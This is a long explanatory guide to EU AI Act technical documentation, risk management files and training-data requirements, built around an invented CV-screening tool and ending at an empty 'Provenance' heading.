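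Part 8 is a copy of the EU declaration of conformity. If the system name or version on it differs from that in part 1, the employer should ask for a corrected copy. A declaration that covers an entire product family without giving a version is weak. Before December 2027 there may be no declaration, which is not the provider's fault.

Part 9 describes how the provider will evaluate the system after sale and includes the provider's monitoring plan. The Commission was originally going to prescribe a binding template for the plan, but under the July amendments it will publish a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. Plans will therefore probably vary a good deal in form.

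For the CV tool, a plan to collect customer complaints would be nearly useless, because employers never meet the suitable applicants it rejects, and those applicants do not know they were suitable. A better plan would have a panel read 300 randomly chosen rejections every quarter. If the tool performs as in the invented figures, the panel should find about 16 suitable applicants in each sample. If it finds 30, the tool may be rejecting closer to 1,500 suitable applicants a year than to 800. The employer should ask how the provider would learn that the tool had started to reject more suitable applicants.

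### Three tests of a file

The documentation is complete if it covers every item in Annex IV or the provider gives a good reason for each omission. A 400-page folder for a hiring tool fails if it has nothing on accuracy for particular groups of applicants, since part 3 requires this and the tool plainly affects different groups. If only photographs of hardware were missing, the folder would pass. An assistant with a list of the nine parts can do most of this check, but should read the entries, because it is easy to count a heading followed by a vague paragraph as present.

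Consistency means that the file, the instructions for use and the sales material give the same intended purpose, user groups and version. The invented provider's file might cover "office and shop jobs" while the instructions refer to "all vacancies" and the website shows a hospital using the tool to rank surgeons. Each document might look fine on its own. But if a third of the employer's applicants want to be engineers, the provider has no evidence about how the tool treats them. The provider should either correct the broader descriptions or test the tool on the other jobs.

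Traceability means that a claim leads to a dated, signed test report on the version being sold. The employer could trace the claim that the tool "finds 80% of suitable applicants" as follows:

1. The figure appears in the sales presentation, in the instructions for use and in part 3 of the file.
2. Part 3 refers to a test report in part 2. The report carries a date in March 2026 and the signature of the head of testing.
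3. The report gives the counts. Of 2,000 suitable applicants in the test, the tool recommended 1,600 for the shortlist, which is indeed 80%.
4. The report identifies the tested system as version 3, but the employer would receive version 5.
5. The change record in part 6 shows that version 4 introduced a new language model.

The 80% figure is therefore correct, but it describes a product the provider no longer sells. The provider may reply, perhaps correctly, that the new model is better, but the employer should still ask it to run the same test on version 5. If version 5 finds only 1,500 of the 2,000, or 75%, the employer can expect to lose about 1,000 suitable applicants a year. If the employer had stopped checking once it saw the signature, it would have accepted the 80% figure.

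A claim can pass this test and still mislead if the provider tested the right version on CVs quite unlike the employer's.

### The Spanish guide and the simplified form

AESIA's guide 15 is the closest thing to a published model of a full file, though it is only an outline with partial examples. It came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies try out the rules together with the authorities, and it is not binding. The examples come from two invented systems, one that evaluates employees for promotion and one that grants aid. The first is similar enough to hiring that the employer can borrow from it directly.

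The guide was last revised on 10 December 2025, so it predates the July 2026 amendments and still leads providers to expect a binding template for the monitoring plan. Some cross-references use the annex numbering of an earlier draft of the Act. It also includes items that Annex IV does not require, such as the qualifications of the development team. The employer should not mark a provider down for omitting these.

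Guide 16 is the manual for a spreadsheet checklist. According to Mondaq, five of the spreadsheet's nine tabs give information and four are for the company to fill in. The company rates how fully it has implemented each recommended measure and how hard the measure would be to implement, and the spreadsheet then generates a plan for the remaining work. A provider that shares its completed spreadsheet is being quite open, since it will contain low ratings. But the provider assigns the ratings itself, so high ones are not evidence about the AI tool.

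Smaller firms may eventually send shorter documentation, but a company that chooses the simplified version of Annex IV must use the Commission's form. The Commission does not seem to have published it yet. Until it does, a provider that sends eight pages and calls them "the simplified documentation under Article 11" cannot have used the required form. Notified bodies will have to accept the form once it exists, but buyers will not.

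AESIA sensibly advises that small companies should still cover every aspect but can assign each part to whoever does that work, since one person often has several roles. For the CV tool, a small provider could describe the architecture in one page and the development process in another, but it should not shorten the signed test report.

### When the model comes from another company

Many providers now build on general-purpose models that they did not train. The invented provider might send each CV to such a model over the internet and turn the model's answer into a recommendation. Annex IV requires the provider to explain how it used, integrated or modified the other company's model, and to describe the training data "where relevant". The provider can explain how it used the model, but it may not know what data the model was trained on.

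It is unclear whether this makes the file incomplete. The provider can argue that it only has to describe data it used itself, such as the CVs in its own tests. An authority could answer that a high-risk system's training data must be of adequate quality, whoever did the training. Article 10 does not expressly settle the point.

The invented provider can get some information because it builds on a general-purpose model. Companies that supply such models must document certain facts about them for the firms that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. According to *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's commentary for small businesses, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent several model companies its first requests for information later that month. The employer only uses the finished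 tool, so it has to get the information through the provider.

The July amendments strengthened the provider's position, because failing to make the written agreement that Article 25 requires between a provider and its suppliers can now lead to a fine. The exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. A provider that downloaded a free model without contacting its developer may therefore need an agreement it does not have.

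If the model company forbids high-risk uses, it is unsettled whether it still has to help. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, points out that such a ban releases the company from one duty to cooperate under Article 25, but the separate duty of component suppliers has no such exception. The employer should ask the provider whether its licence permits use in hiring, since a tool that breaches its supplier's terms could stop working at short notice.

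A good entry on such a model gives its name and exact version, explains why the provider chose it, and states what the provider does not know about it. AESIA also wants the entry to describe the model's drawbacks and the measures taken against them. A copied model card or a marketing phrase such as "powered by industry-leading AI" is a poor substitute.

Tests of the finished tool can make up for much of the missing information. An employer that wants to know whether the tool finds suitable applicants can learn more from testing it on 2,000 well-chosen CVs than from a description of billions of web pages. But tests give less assurance about rare failures. They can also mislead if the test CVs were in the model's training data, which nobody can rule out without knowing what that data contained. The employer should treat an entry that lacks this information as a known gap and prefer tests on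 CVs that were never public.

### Changes after the purchase

Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

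The provider must describe pre-determined changes, meaning those it planned and assessed in advance, in part 2 of the file. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because the more broadly they define the original assessment, the more they can change later without repeating it. The employer should therefore read this entry closely. An entry such as "We may improve the model from time to time" would let the provider make whatever changes it liked. A proper entry might schedule retraining every six months and allow the release of a new version only if it finds at least 78% of the suitable applicants in a fixed test.

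The table adapts Schnurr's cases to the invented tool and adds the last row.

| Change | Who makes it | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining within limits set out in the file | Provider | No |
| Adding video analysis and using the tool for internal promotions, with data from performance reviews | Employer | Probably |
| Extending the tool from shop jobs to all vacancies | Employer | Unclear |
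| Retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Employer | Unclear, unless the provider planned for it |
| Lowering the shortlisting cut-off in the settings | Employer | Unclear, but safer within a documented range |
| Replacing the underlying language model | Provider | Depends on what the provider planned and how performance changes |
| Altering the language model without notice | Model supplier | Unclear, and the provider may not know |

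An employer can change the tool's results by moving the cut-off, without touching any code. Suppose it lowers the cut-off so that the tool shortlists 7,000 applicants and finds 3,600 of the 4,000 suitable ones. The tool now misses 400 suitable applicants instead of 800, but recruiters have to read 3,400 unsuitable CVs and may start to skim. AESIA expects the file to give the possible ranges of configurable parameters. If the new cut-off lies inside the range the provider assessed, the employer has a good argument that the provider foresaw the change.

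Silent updates are harder to detect. If the tool sends CVs to a model on another company's servers, that company can replace the model while the tool still displays "version 5". The provider's test reports then describe the tool with a model it no longer uses. A careful provider fixes the exact model version in its contract where the supplier allows this, runs a standard set of CVs through the tool every week, and records any shift in part 6. The employer can also regularly run a small set of its own, such as fifty CVs. If the tool normally gives stable answers but its recommendations for the same CVs become noticeably different, some part of the system has changed.

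In Schnurr's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and its provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. Another company's ward alarm uses that score to set its thresholds, so the alarm may get worse although nobody has changed it or done anything improper. Part 1 of the alarm's file should list the scoring system among those the alarm interacts with, which is one reason to read that part carefully.

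Many minor updates can also add up to a substantial change, and Schnurr suggests that regulators consider checking for this periodically. An employer can include a similar check in its contract by requiring the provider to repeat the original test once a year.

An employer that makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties under Article 25. If it added video analysis to the CV tool, it would have to write technical documentation, assess conformity, sign the declaration and register the system. The original provider would no longer be the provider of that system and might not know about the change, since the Act does not appear to require anyone to tell it. Before changing anything beyond the ordinary settings, the employer should ask the provider in writing whether its assessment covered the change.

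Much of this should become clearer. Besides its guidelines on Article 25, the Commission plans separate ones on substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a notice on a Cypriot website.

### Documentation in practice, and the paperwork objection

Providers do not have to publish Annex IV files, so outsiders cannot count how many are complete, and researchers have had to study voluntary documents instead. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the limitations and evaluation sections much less often. These were not files for high-risk systems, and developers' habits may have changed since, but the pattern suggests that a buyer short of time should begin with parts 3 and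 4.

Critics of documentation rules argue that they reward paperwork over safety. For example, one provider might spend three months improving its tool until it finds 85% of suitable applicants, but have a thin file. Another might leave its tool at 80% and pay consultants for 400 polished pages. An employer that judged the providers by their files might choose the second and lose 200 more suitable applicants a year.

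The first provider could not know about the 85% without measuring it, so it should already have the test report, which is the most valuable document in the file. It only has to date, sign and show it. Consultants can write an excellent description of a risk process, but they cannot honestly report a test that nobody ran. An employer that checks traceability first will therefore favour the better tool.

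This reply is weaker for the entries that require little beyond writing. Detailed architecture diagrams take a small firm considerable time to produce, and an employer learns almost nothing from them about who gets rejected. The rules on changes could also make tools worse if a provider leaves a known fault alone because fixing it would trigger a new assessment. Schnurr warns against reading "substantial modification" so broadly that this happens. CERRE's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would gain from a narrow reading, but the concern is reasonable. Schnurr also cites the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. If the invented provider fixed the misreading of two-column CVs, it would have to test the recommendations again, but it could leave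 the description of its servers unchanged.

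## The risk management file

Part 5 of the technical documentation only has to describe the provider's risk management system. The risk management file holds the underlying records of what the provider thought could go wrong, how often it expected each problem, how much harm it would accept and what it did about the rest. If anyone at the invented provider decided that wrongly rejecting 800 suitable applicants a year was tolerable, the file should record who made that decision and when.

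Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, but it does not use the term "risk management file". The July 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, did not change the article. The term comes from medical devices and reached AI through prEN 18228, a draft European standard of May 2026 that is meant to support Article 9. The draft defines the file as the set of records and other documents that risk management produces, according to *AI Risk Management*, a page from the standards retailer iTeh Standards. A provider that says it has no such file may have all of its contents under other names, so the employer should ask for the records.

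The draft may still change. Consultation on it in Germany ran until 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN. iTeh Standards lists publication for the end of March 2027.

### From hazard to harm

Suppose a suitable applicant sends the employer a CV laid out in two columns. The tool reads across both columns, loses half her work history and recommends rejection. A recruiter with sixty CVs to review before lunch accepts the recommendation. The table applies the terms to this example. Their meanings follow the draft, except for "risk scenario".

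| Term | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The tool misreads CVs with two columns |
| Risk scenario | The chain of events that leads from the hazard to a person's exposure | She sends such a CV, and the tool loses half her work history and recommends rejection |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people to the hazard | Her application is in the reject pile, with only a hurried recruiter to rescue it |
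| Harm | Damage to health, or interference with a fundamental right | The employer turns her down because of a work history that is wrong |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | The share of applications that end this way |
| Severity | How serious the possible consequences are | A lost job, and perhaps months on a lower income |
| Risk | The combination of probability and severity | How often this happens, taken together with how bad it is |
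| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the control measures | The misread CVs that still get past both the repaired software and the recruiters |

Discrimination is a harm, though it is easy to enter as a hazard. An entry that names only the harm doesn't show engineers what to repair, whereas "misreads CVs with two columns" identifies the fault.

A hazardous situation does not always lead to harm, because the recruiter might still read the CV properly and shortlist the applicant. The tool's 800 wrong recommendations a year are hazardous situations, and they become harms only when recruiters accept them. The draft's notion of probability includes both people's exposure to the hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. If the tool wrongly recommends rejecting 4% of applications and recruiters accept one in ten of those recommendations, the probability of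 harm is 0.4%.

Severity is how bad one occurrence is. A provider that rates wrongful rejection as "low severity, since few applicants are affected" has counted the small number of applicants twice, under both probability and severity.

The definition of harm also gives providers room to dismiss random mistakes. Nobody has a fundamental right to a particular job, so a provider could argue that only a discriminatory mistake causes harm in the legal sense. The argument has some merit, but a buyer should not accept it. The Act's recitals cite the effect on people's careers and livelihoods as a reason for treating recruitment systems as high-risk. EU data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate, and a record with only half of someone's work history is not accurate.

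### Whose risk it is

The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes "risk faced by organizations". Most companies also keep a register of the risks they face, often along the lines of ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. The invented provider's register might list lawsuits, lost customers and bad press.

A business register can rank problems in the opposite order from a risk management file. The applicant with the two-column CV will probably never learn why the employer turned her down, so she won't sue or complain. Her case therefore costs the provider nothing and gets a low score in the register. In the risk management file, her ignorance makes the risk worse, because she cannot limit the harm by objecting. The 1,800 unsuitable applicants on the shortlist add to the employer's costs, because it has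 to read their CVs, but nobody's rights suffer. If the severity column contains "reputational damage" or "fine of up to €15 million", the provider has sent a business register instead of a risk management file.

### The debt to medical devices

The draft takes its definition of the risk management file from the 2019 European edition of ISO 14971, the international standard that medical device manufacturers use to manage risk. The draft's clauses also follow much the same order as the standard's, from analysis through evaluation and control to overall residual risk, review and information from use. The draft defines harm differently, though. The committee took the definition in an international safety guide, added interference with fundamental rights, and kept damage to property or the environment only where it can hurt people.

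Unlike Article 9, ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer weigh a risk against the medical benefit when it cannot practicably reduce the risk any further. A dangerous operation can therefore be acceptable because the disease is worse. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* lists the missing risk-benefit analysis as one of the Act's faults. The omission seems easier to defend for hiring than for surgery, because a patient gets both the benefit and the risk, while the CV tool saves the employer reading time and the applicants bear its mistakes.

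The question of how far a firm must reduce risk also comes from medical device regulation. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of legal research, the Commission insisted that manufacturers reduce device risks as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations, and required a matching change to the ISO standard. The industry's responses showed uncertainty about when to stop, since one more measure is always possible. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act used the same criterion. The final Article 9 requires risk reduction through design "in as far as technically feasible" and a remaining risk that is "judged to be acceptable".

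Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets this as the safety principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a firm may stop reducing a risk once the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. That is plausible, but Article 9 does not mention cost. A provider that rejected a design change because of its cost should record that reason openly and expect some argument about it.

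Article 9(10) already lets makers of medical devices and other regulated products combine AI risk management with the procedures that their product law requires. The July amendments also require the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 on when equally protective product law can replace parts of the AI requirements.

### Criteria before analysis

The draft fills in the steps of the process that Article 9 requires, and the contents list from DIN gives their order.

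The provider begins with acceptability criteria, its rules for how much risk it will accept. These come in clause 4, before the analysis in clause 6, so the provider commits to them before it has any results to protect. The draft requires objective criteria but sets no acceptable level. No single figure could suit both a CV tool and a surgical robot, but leaving the level open gives providers a great deal of freedom. The CV tool would need a strong control to meet a limit of 0.5% of applications but no control to meet a limit of 5%, and the provider could still say that it had set a criterion.

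The draft defines acceptable risk by what society's current values allow, so a limit taken from whatever the tool already achieves does not meet that definition. It also recommends consulting affected people when setting the criteria, and accepts that advocacy groups, legal representatives and similar bodies can speak for them. The employer can ask whom the provider consulted.

In the analysis, the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of normal use and the risks that misuse may cause. In the draft, misuse can be unintentional. In a busy month, for example, an employer may stop reading the recommended rejections and send the refusals automatically. This kind of shortcut is the most likely misuse here, so a hazard list that includes hackers but omits it is incomplete.

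Article 9 seems to require a provider to control the risks of misuse as well as estimate them, though its wording is loose. A provider might argue that it need only estimate them, because paragraph 2(d) ties the control measures to the risks in paragraph 2(a), which arise in intended use. That argument is hard to defend, because paragraph 5 requires the provider to reduce the risks identified and evaluated under any part of paragraph 2.

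The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. An employer that takes on apprentices, for example, will get applications from sixteen-year-olds. The draft also treats people as vulnerable if their circumstances make them depend on the system's decisions for their livelihood, and it lists job loss as a temporary cause of vulnerability. Many of any employer's applicants are vulnerable under that definition.

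### Estimates and thresholds

The provider then estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The figure of 800 should come from a test, and the entry should give its margin of error. The provider next evaluates the risk by comparing the estimate with the criteria. Here 800 is far above a limit of 100, so the provider has to act.

Article 9 requires testing to find the most suitable control measures and to show that the system performs consistently and meets the legal requirements. The provider may test at any stage but must test before it first sells the system. It must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The 78% minimum for retrained versions of the CV tool would be one such threshold.

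The threshold must be set before the test, because a provider that has already seen the result can choose a threshold it passes, such as 75% after scoring 76%. The draft makes the test plan part of the risk management file, so a reviewer can compare the date of the plan with the date of the test report.

### The order of controls

Article 9(5) ranks the ways of reducing a risk. The provider must first eliminate or reduce it through design as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards for what it cannot eliminate, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the CV tool the options might look like this:

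| Kind of control | Example | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The provider repairs the software that reads two-column CVs, or lowers the cut-off for shortlisting | For every applicant, whatever the recruiter does |
| Safeguard | The tool blocks a refusal until a recruiter has opened the CV | When the recruiter also reads it with care |
| Information | The instructions warn that the tool often misreads two-column CVs | When somebody has read the warning and remembers it on a busy day |

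The order reflects how many things have to go right for each kind of control to work. Human review, which providers tend to describe as a safeguard, is one only if the provider built it into the tool. If the instructions just ask employers to check rejections, the control counts as information, the weakest of the three kinds, and it depends on people the provider neither employs nor supervises.

Controls can also interfere with one another, and Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider this. For example, if the provider lowers the cut-off, the tool misses fewer suitable applicants, but recruiters get longer shortlists and may have less time to review the rejected applications.

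After choosing its controls, the provider must implement and verify them. The draft defines verification as confirmation through objective evidence, meaning data from a test, a measurement or an observation, so a manager's written statement of confidence in recruiters does not qualify.

### What remains, and what use reveals

The provider must judge the residual risk of each hazard acceptable, and then the overall residual risk of the system. The second judgement stops a provider from getting a large risk accepted by dividing it into small ones. Suppose the provider split wrongful rejection into eight hazards, such as unusual layouts, career breaks and foreign degrees, each with 100 cases a year and a limit of 100. Every hazard would be within its limit without any control, and the tool would still wrongly reject 800 people a year.

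Overall risk also includes combinations of hazards. An older applicant with a foreign degree and a two-column CV might face three hazards at once, and a file that assesses them separately will underestimate that applicant's chance of rejection.

Once the tool is on the market, Article 9 requires the provider to use its monitoring data to evaluate further risks. If the provider's quarterly panel found far more suitable applicants among the rejections than the file predicts, the provider would have to change the estimate and repeat the evaluation, and perhaps choose new controls. Estimates that have not changed since the first sale suggest either that the provider understood the tool very well from the start or that nobody is checking them.

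### What Article 9(3) leaves out

Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by giving adequate technical information. If an employer writes job requirements that shut out part-time workers, or decides to reject every applicant from a certain town, the provider can do little about it. It is less clear whether Article 9(3) covers wider effects. When forty employers buy the same tool and it misreads the layout of an application, the applicant can lose forty chances instead of one, and no single employer will notice.

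Read literally, the exclusion oddly lets a provider record less about the risks it can do least about. If no available design could make the tool reasonably accurate for people with unusual careers, the provider might call that risk irreducible and leave it out, when it should be a reason not to sell the tool for judging those people. But a warning probably counts as technical information. If the provider tells employers not to use the tool for such applicants, it has reduced the risk, so Article 9 covers it. On this reading, the exclusion would cover very few of the risks a provider knows about.

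Risks that fall outside Article 9(3) are left to the employer's own assessments. The employer should therefore ask the provider for a list of the risks it excluded under that provision, with reasons. The list can be short, but if the provider never considered which risks to exclude, the file may have unintended gaps.

### One row of the CV tool's file

The invented provider's file contains this entry:

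| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Wrongful rejection of suitable applicants |
| Risk before control | 800 of 20,000 applications a year (4%) |
| Acceptable limit | 0.5%, or 100 a year |
| Control | Recruiters review all recommended rejections and catch 90% of the wrong ones |
| Residual risk | 80 a year (0.4%) |
| Decision | Acceptable |

The arithmetic is correct. The hazard column lists a harm instead of a hazard. This is a common shortcut, and forgivable if the causes appear elsewhere in the file. The reviewer should focus on the limit, the 90% and the choice of control.

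The employer should find out who set the 0.5% limit and when. If the head of product set it in January and the provider tested the tool in March, the limit was a commitment made before the results were known. If it was set in April, the provider already knew about the 800 wrongful rejections and could choose a limit it was able to meet. The employer should also ask why the limit is a share of all applications. A limit of 100 wrongful rejections is 0.5% of all applications but 2.5% of the 4,000 suitable applicants, who are the only people the error can hurt. A limit tied to all applications also loosens when more unsuitable people apply. With 40,000 applications and the same 4,000 suitable applicants, 0.5% would allow 200 wrongful rejections. If fifty employers of this size use the tool, a residual risk of 80 wrongful rejections at each means 4,000 people a year.

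The row's conclusion depends on recruiters catching 90% of the tool's wrong recommendations. To stay within the limit, they must catch at least 700 of the 800, or 87.5%, so the provider has very little room for error. At 85%, the tool and the recruiters together would wrongly reject 120 people. The number of wrong recommendations is also uncertain. If version 5 of the tool finds only 75% of suitable applicants, it makes 1,000 wrong recommendations, and a catch rate of 90% then leaves 100 uncaught, which is exactly the limit.

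The provider may have measured the 90% figure in a trial with recruiters, taken it from research on another kind of software, or made it up. Only a trial with recruiters at a realistic workload would be good evidence, and even then the employer should test the figure with its own staff before buying.

The provider also went straight to human review, although Article 9 puts design first. Judging by earlier figures for the tool, a lower cut-off would probably reduce the wrong rejections from 800 to 400. Recruiters would then need to catch only 75% of them to meet the limit, and at 90% only 40 would remain. The row assumes that recruiters carefully review all 15,000 recommended rejections, which means they read every application whatever the cut-off. The provider therefore has little basis for objecting, as it may, that its customers don't want to read 2,000 more shortlisted CVs. If recruiters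 don't review all the rejections carefully, the 90% is false. The control also requires most of the reading that employers bought the tool to avoid.

The provider may have good answers to all of this. Perhaps it tried a lower cut-off and found that the extra shortlisted candidates were nearly all unsuitable. In that case the file should document the trial so that the reviewer can check it.

### Scoring harm to rights

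The draft counts both a broken arm and a discriminatory rejection as harms, and its definition of risk applies to both. Lawyers disagree about whether a provider can handle the two kinds of harm with the same method.

Makers of physical products accept that some units will fail and try to keep the number low, but a person whose rights an employer has violated can go to court however rare such violations are, and the court will not ask whether they fell within an accepted limit. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls the acceptance of residual risk "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that technical standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a judge must establish them. Lasmar Almada and Petit (2025), in *The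 EU AI Act*, warn that the Act's combination of product safety and rights protection can fail.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act (2026)* defends measuring risk, describing it as intertwined with protecting rights, because the Act aims for a risk to rights that is sufficiently low when balanced against the system's purpose. Judges also weigh interests. For most rights, they ask whether an interference serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary, and they need facts about how many people it affects and how badly. The paper opposes simply multiplying severity by probability, because a very grave but very rare harm would get a mild score, while the Act treats various impacts as unacceptable whatever their probability. It therefore argues for looking at severity first.

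The draft standard makes some allowance for these concerns. It distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever restrict, from qualified rights, which the law allows people to interfere with under certain conditions. For an absolute right, a risk limit above zero makes no sense. The draft also recognises that somebody can interfere with a right without causing any loss, for instance by reading another person's data without consent. Annex C covers who has a legal duty to respect a right, how strong the right is and how far an interference goes, and it treats acceptability criteria for rights separately. The annex is informative, so a provider could ignore it and still claim to follow the standard.

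The CV tool's risk score does not depend on which applicants are harmed. Suppose 80 suitable applicants a year still lose out after human review. They might be a random mix, or 70 of them might be over fifty. The residual risk is 0.4% in both cases, which is within the limit. But in the second case the employer may be discriminating by age, and a total below 100 would not be a defence.

A provider should certainly count these harms, because otherwise nobody would discover the age pattern. But it should not add the result to a general score, where fewer errors elsewhere or faster hiring can offset it. Discrimination needs its own row in the file, with a comparison between groups and a criterion that good results elsewhere cannot offset. As Teichmann points out, the Act gives no numerical threshold for acceptable bias, and balancing benefits against rights takes political and ethical judgement.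 The provider still has to make that judgement before it can sell the system. "Acceptable" in its file means that the provider decided to go ahead, which does not help a court decide whether the harm was lawful.

### Risk matrices

Providers often replace the numbers with a coloured grid called a risk matrix. One axis has classes of probability, the other has classes of severity, and each cell is green, amber or red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can give very different risks the same rating and even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

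If the CV tool's matrix counts any harm that affects fewer than 1% of applications as "low probability", residual risks of 0.4% and 0.9% get the same colour. But the first affects 80 people a year and the second affects 180, which is well over the limit.

The matrix can also rank faults in the wrong order. Suppose one fault keeps 180 applicants a year out of work for five extra weeks each, and another keeps 220 out for three. The first loses 900 weeks of work and the second 660. If the matrix treats anything between two and eight weeks as "moderate", both faults get the same severity, but the second falls in a higher probability class because it affects 1.1% of applications rather than 0.9%. The provider would then repair the less harmful fault first. Cox showed that when rare harms are severe and common ones mild, as is very often the case, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing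 at random.

Matrices are defensible because providers often have no reliable numbers, particularly for harm to rights, and the draft expressly does not require a numerical measure of severity. A grid also makes people discuss each hazard, and a personnel manager can read it in a minute. Cox himself recommended caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind the grid, rather than a ban.

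A matrix is harmless as an index to the file but becomes a problem when it replaces a number that the provider has. The employer should ask for the count behind each green cell, the boundaries between the classes, and the date the provider set those boundaries. Moving a boundary from 0.3% to 0.5% would turn the CV tool's row green without reducing the risk to applicants.

### Signs of a file written after the fact

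A provider can write a convincing risk management file in a fortnight, after it has finished the product. Some traces are hard to remove:

- The limits carry later dates than the test results, or every record has the same author and the same week.
- Residual risks sit just below their limits in row after row. One 0.4% against a limit of 0.5% means little, but ten such rows would be a remarkable coincidence.
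- Nothing ever failed. A real file contains abandoned designs, tests that the system did not pass, and arguments.
- Every control is a feature that the product already had or a sentence in the manual, so the analysis apparently changed nothing.
- An entry dated to version 3 mentions the language model that arrived with version 4.
- The hazards would fit any software. "Inaccurate output" and "data breach" appear, and two-column CVs do not.
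- Customers have reported faults, but the estimates are the same as before the first sale.

The employer can test several of these by asking the provider to export the revision history of two or three rows from its system. A provider that kept the file in a single word-processing document may have no history to show, which is careless but not dishonest.

A risk management file written after the system was built can still be sound. Many hiring tools are older than the Act, and their providers had no reason to keep such records at the time. If a provider writes "we reconstructed this analysis in 2026, and we set the limits after seeing the results", the employer can judge how far to rely on those limits. The next version will be a better test because the provider can set the limits before seeing the results.

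## Training data: origin, labels and errors

The invented provider's risk management file starts from an estimate that the CV tool wrongly rejects 800 suitable applicants a year. The estimate comes from a test, which can only compare the tool's recommendations with answers that somebody recorded earlier. Training has the same limit, because the tool learned whom to recommend from past answers. To check the 80% figure, a reviewer has to find out what those answers were, who gave them and how they got into the data.

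Suppose the provider trained the tool on 60,000 applications from three earlier customers and tested it on another 10,000. The customers' recruiters had invited 2,000 of these 10,000 applicants to an interview. The tool recommended 1,600 of those 2,000, and the provider reported that the tool finds 80% of suitable applicants.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. The data must suit the intended purpose and adequately represent the people the system will be used on. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible".

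| Point in Article 10 | Possible entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Design choices | Why the provider used CVs and left out cover letters |
| Origin and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection | Three employers collected the applications between 2019 and 2024 to fill vacancies |
| Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | How the provider turned files into text, removed duplicates and attached the recruiters' decisions |
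| Assumptions about what the data measure | An invitation to interview indicates suitability |
| Availability, quantity and suitability | Plenty of office applications, fewer for shop jobs |
| Possible bias, and measures against it | Invitation rates by sex and age, and what the provider changed as a result |
| Gaps and shortcomings | Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed |

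The relevance of data depends on the task. A tool could learn from a million online career profiles that "sales associate" and "shop assistant" are similar jobs. But the profiles contain no hiring decisions, so they are irrelevant to testing whether the tool recommends the right people.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal required data to be error-free and complete, which no large data set could satisfy. The final wording requires this only "to the best extent possible". A provider can show that it meets this standard by reporting how it looked for errors, how many it found and why it stopped looking, so "we checked 500 records and 14 were wrong" is a better answer than "our data are error-free". *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used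 test sets were wrong.

Errors in test data can make a tool look worse as well as better. If 100 of the 2,000 "invited" entries were typing mistakes, and the tool rightly rejected those 100 people, the provider would count the correct rejections as misses. The tool would have found 1,600 of 1,900 people, or 84%, rather than the reported 80%.

A system that involves no training, such as one that applies hand-written rules, has to meet these criteria only for its test data.

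### The two draft standards

Two European standards should eventually let reviewers check compliance with Article 10 point by point. The first, prEN 18284, sets metrics and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. The second, prEN 18283, covers bias in the data and bias from the algorithm's design. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the drafters aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. Both were still under development in July, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

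DIN's standard *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) includes in its scope bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A provider that specified "recommend the people our customers used to invite" could argue that a tool which repeats the customers' prejudices is working as specified. That argument should fail, and the employer should hold the provider to Article 10, which covers any bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not anybody wanted it.

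Providers can already use the ISO/IEC 5259 series, which covers data quality for machine learning, and the European technical report CEN/CLC/TR 18115. The European report adapts such quality models and maps them to the AI Act, according to iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*. The article *Standardised bias?* points out that this report is a technical recommendation and not a standard, so nobody can "conform" to it in the legal sense.

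### Provenance

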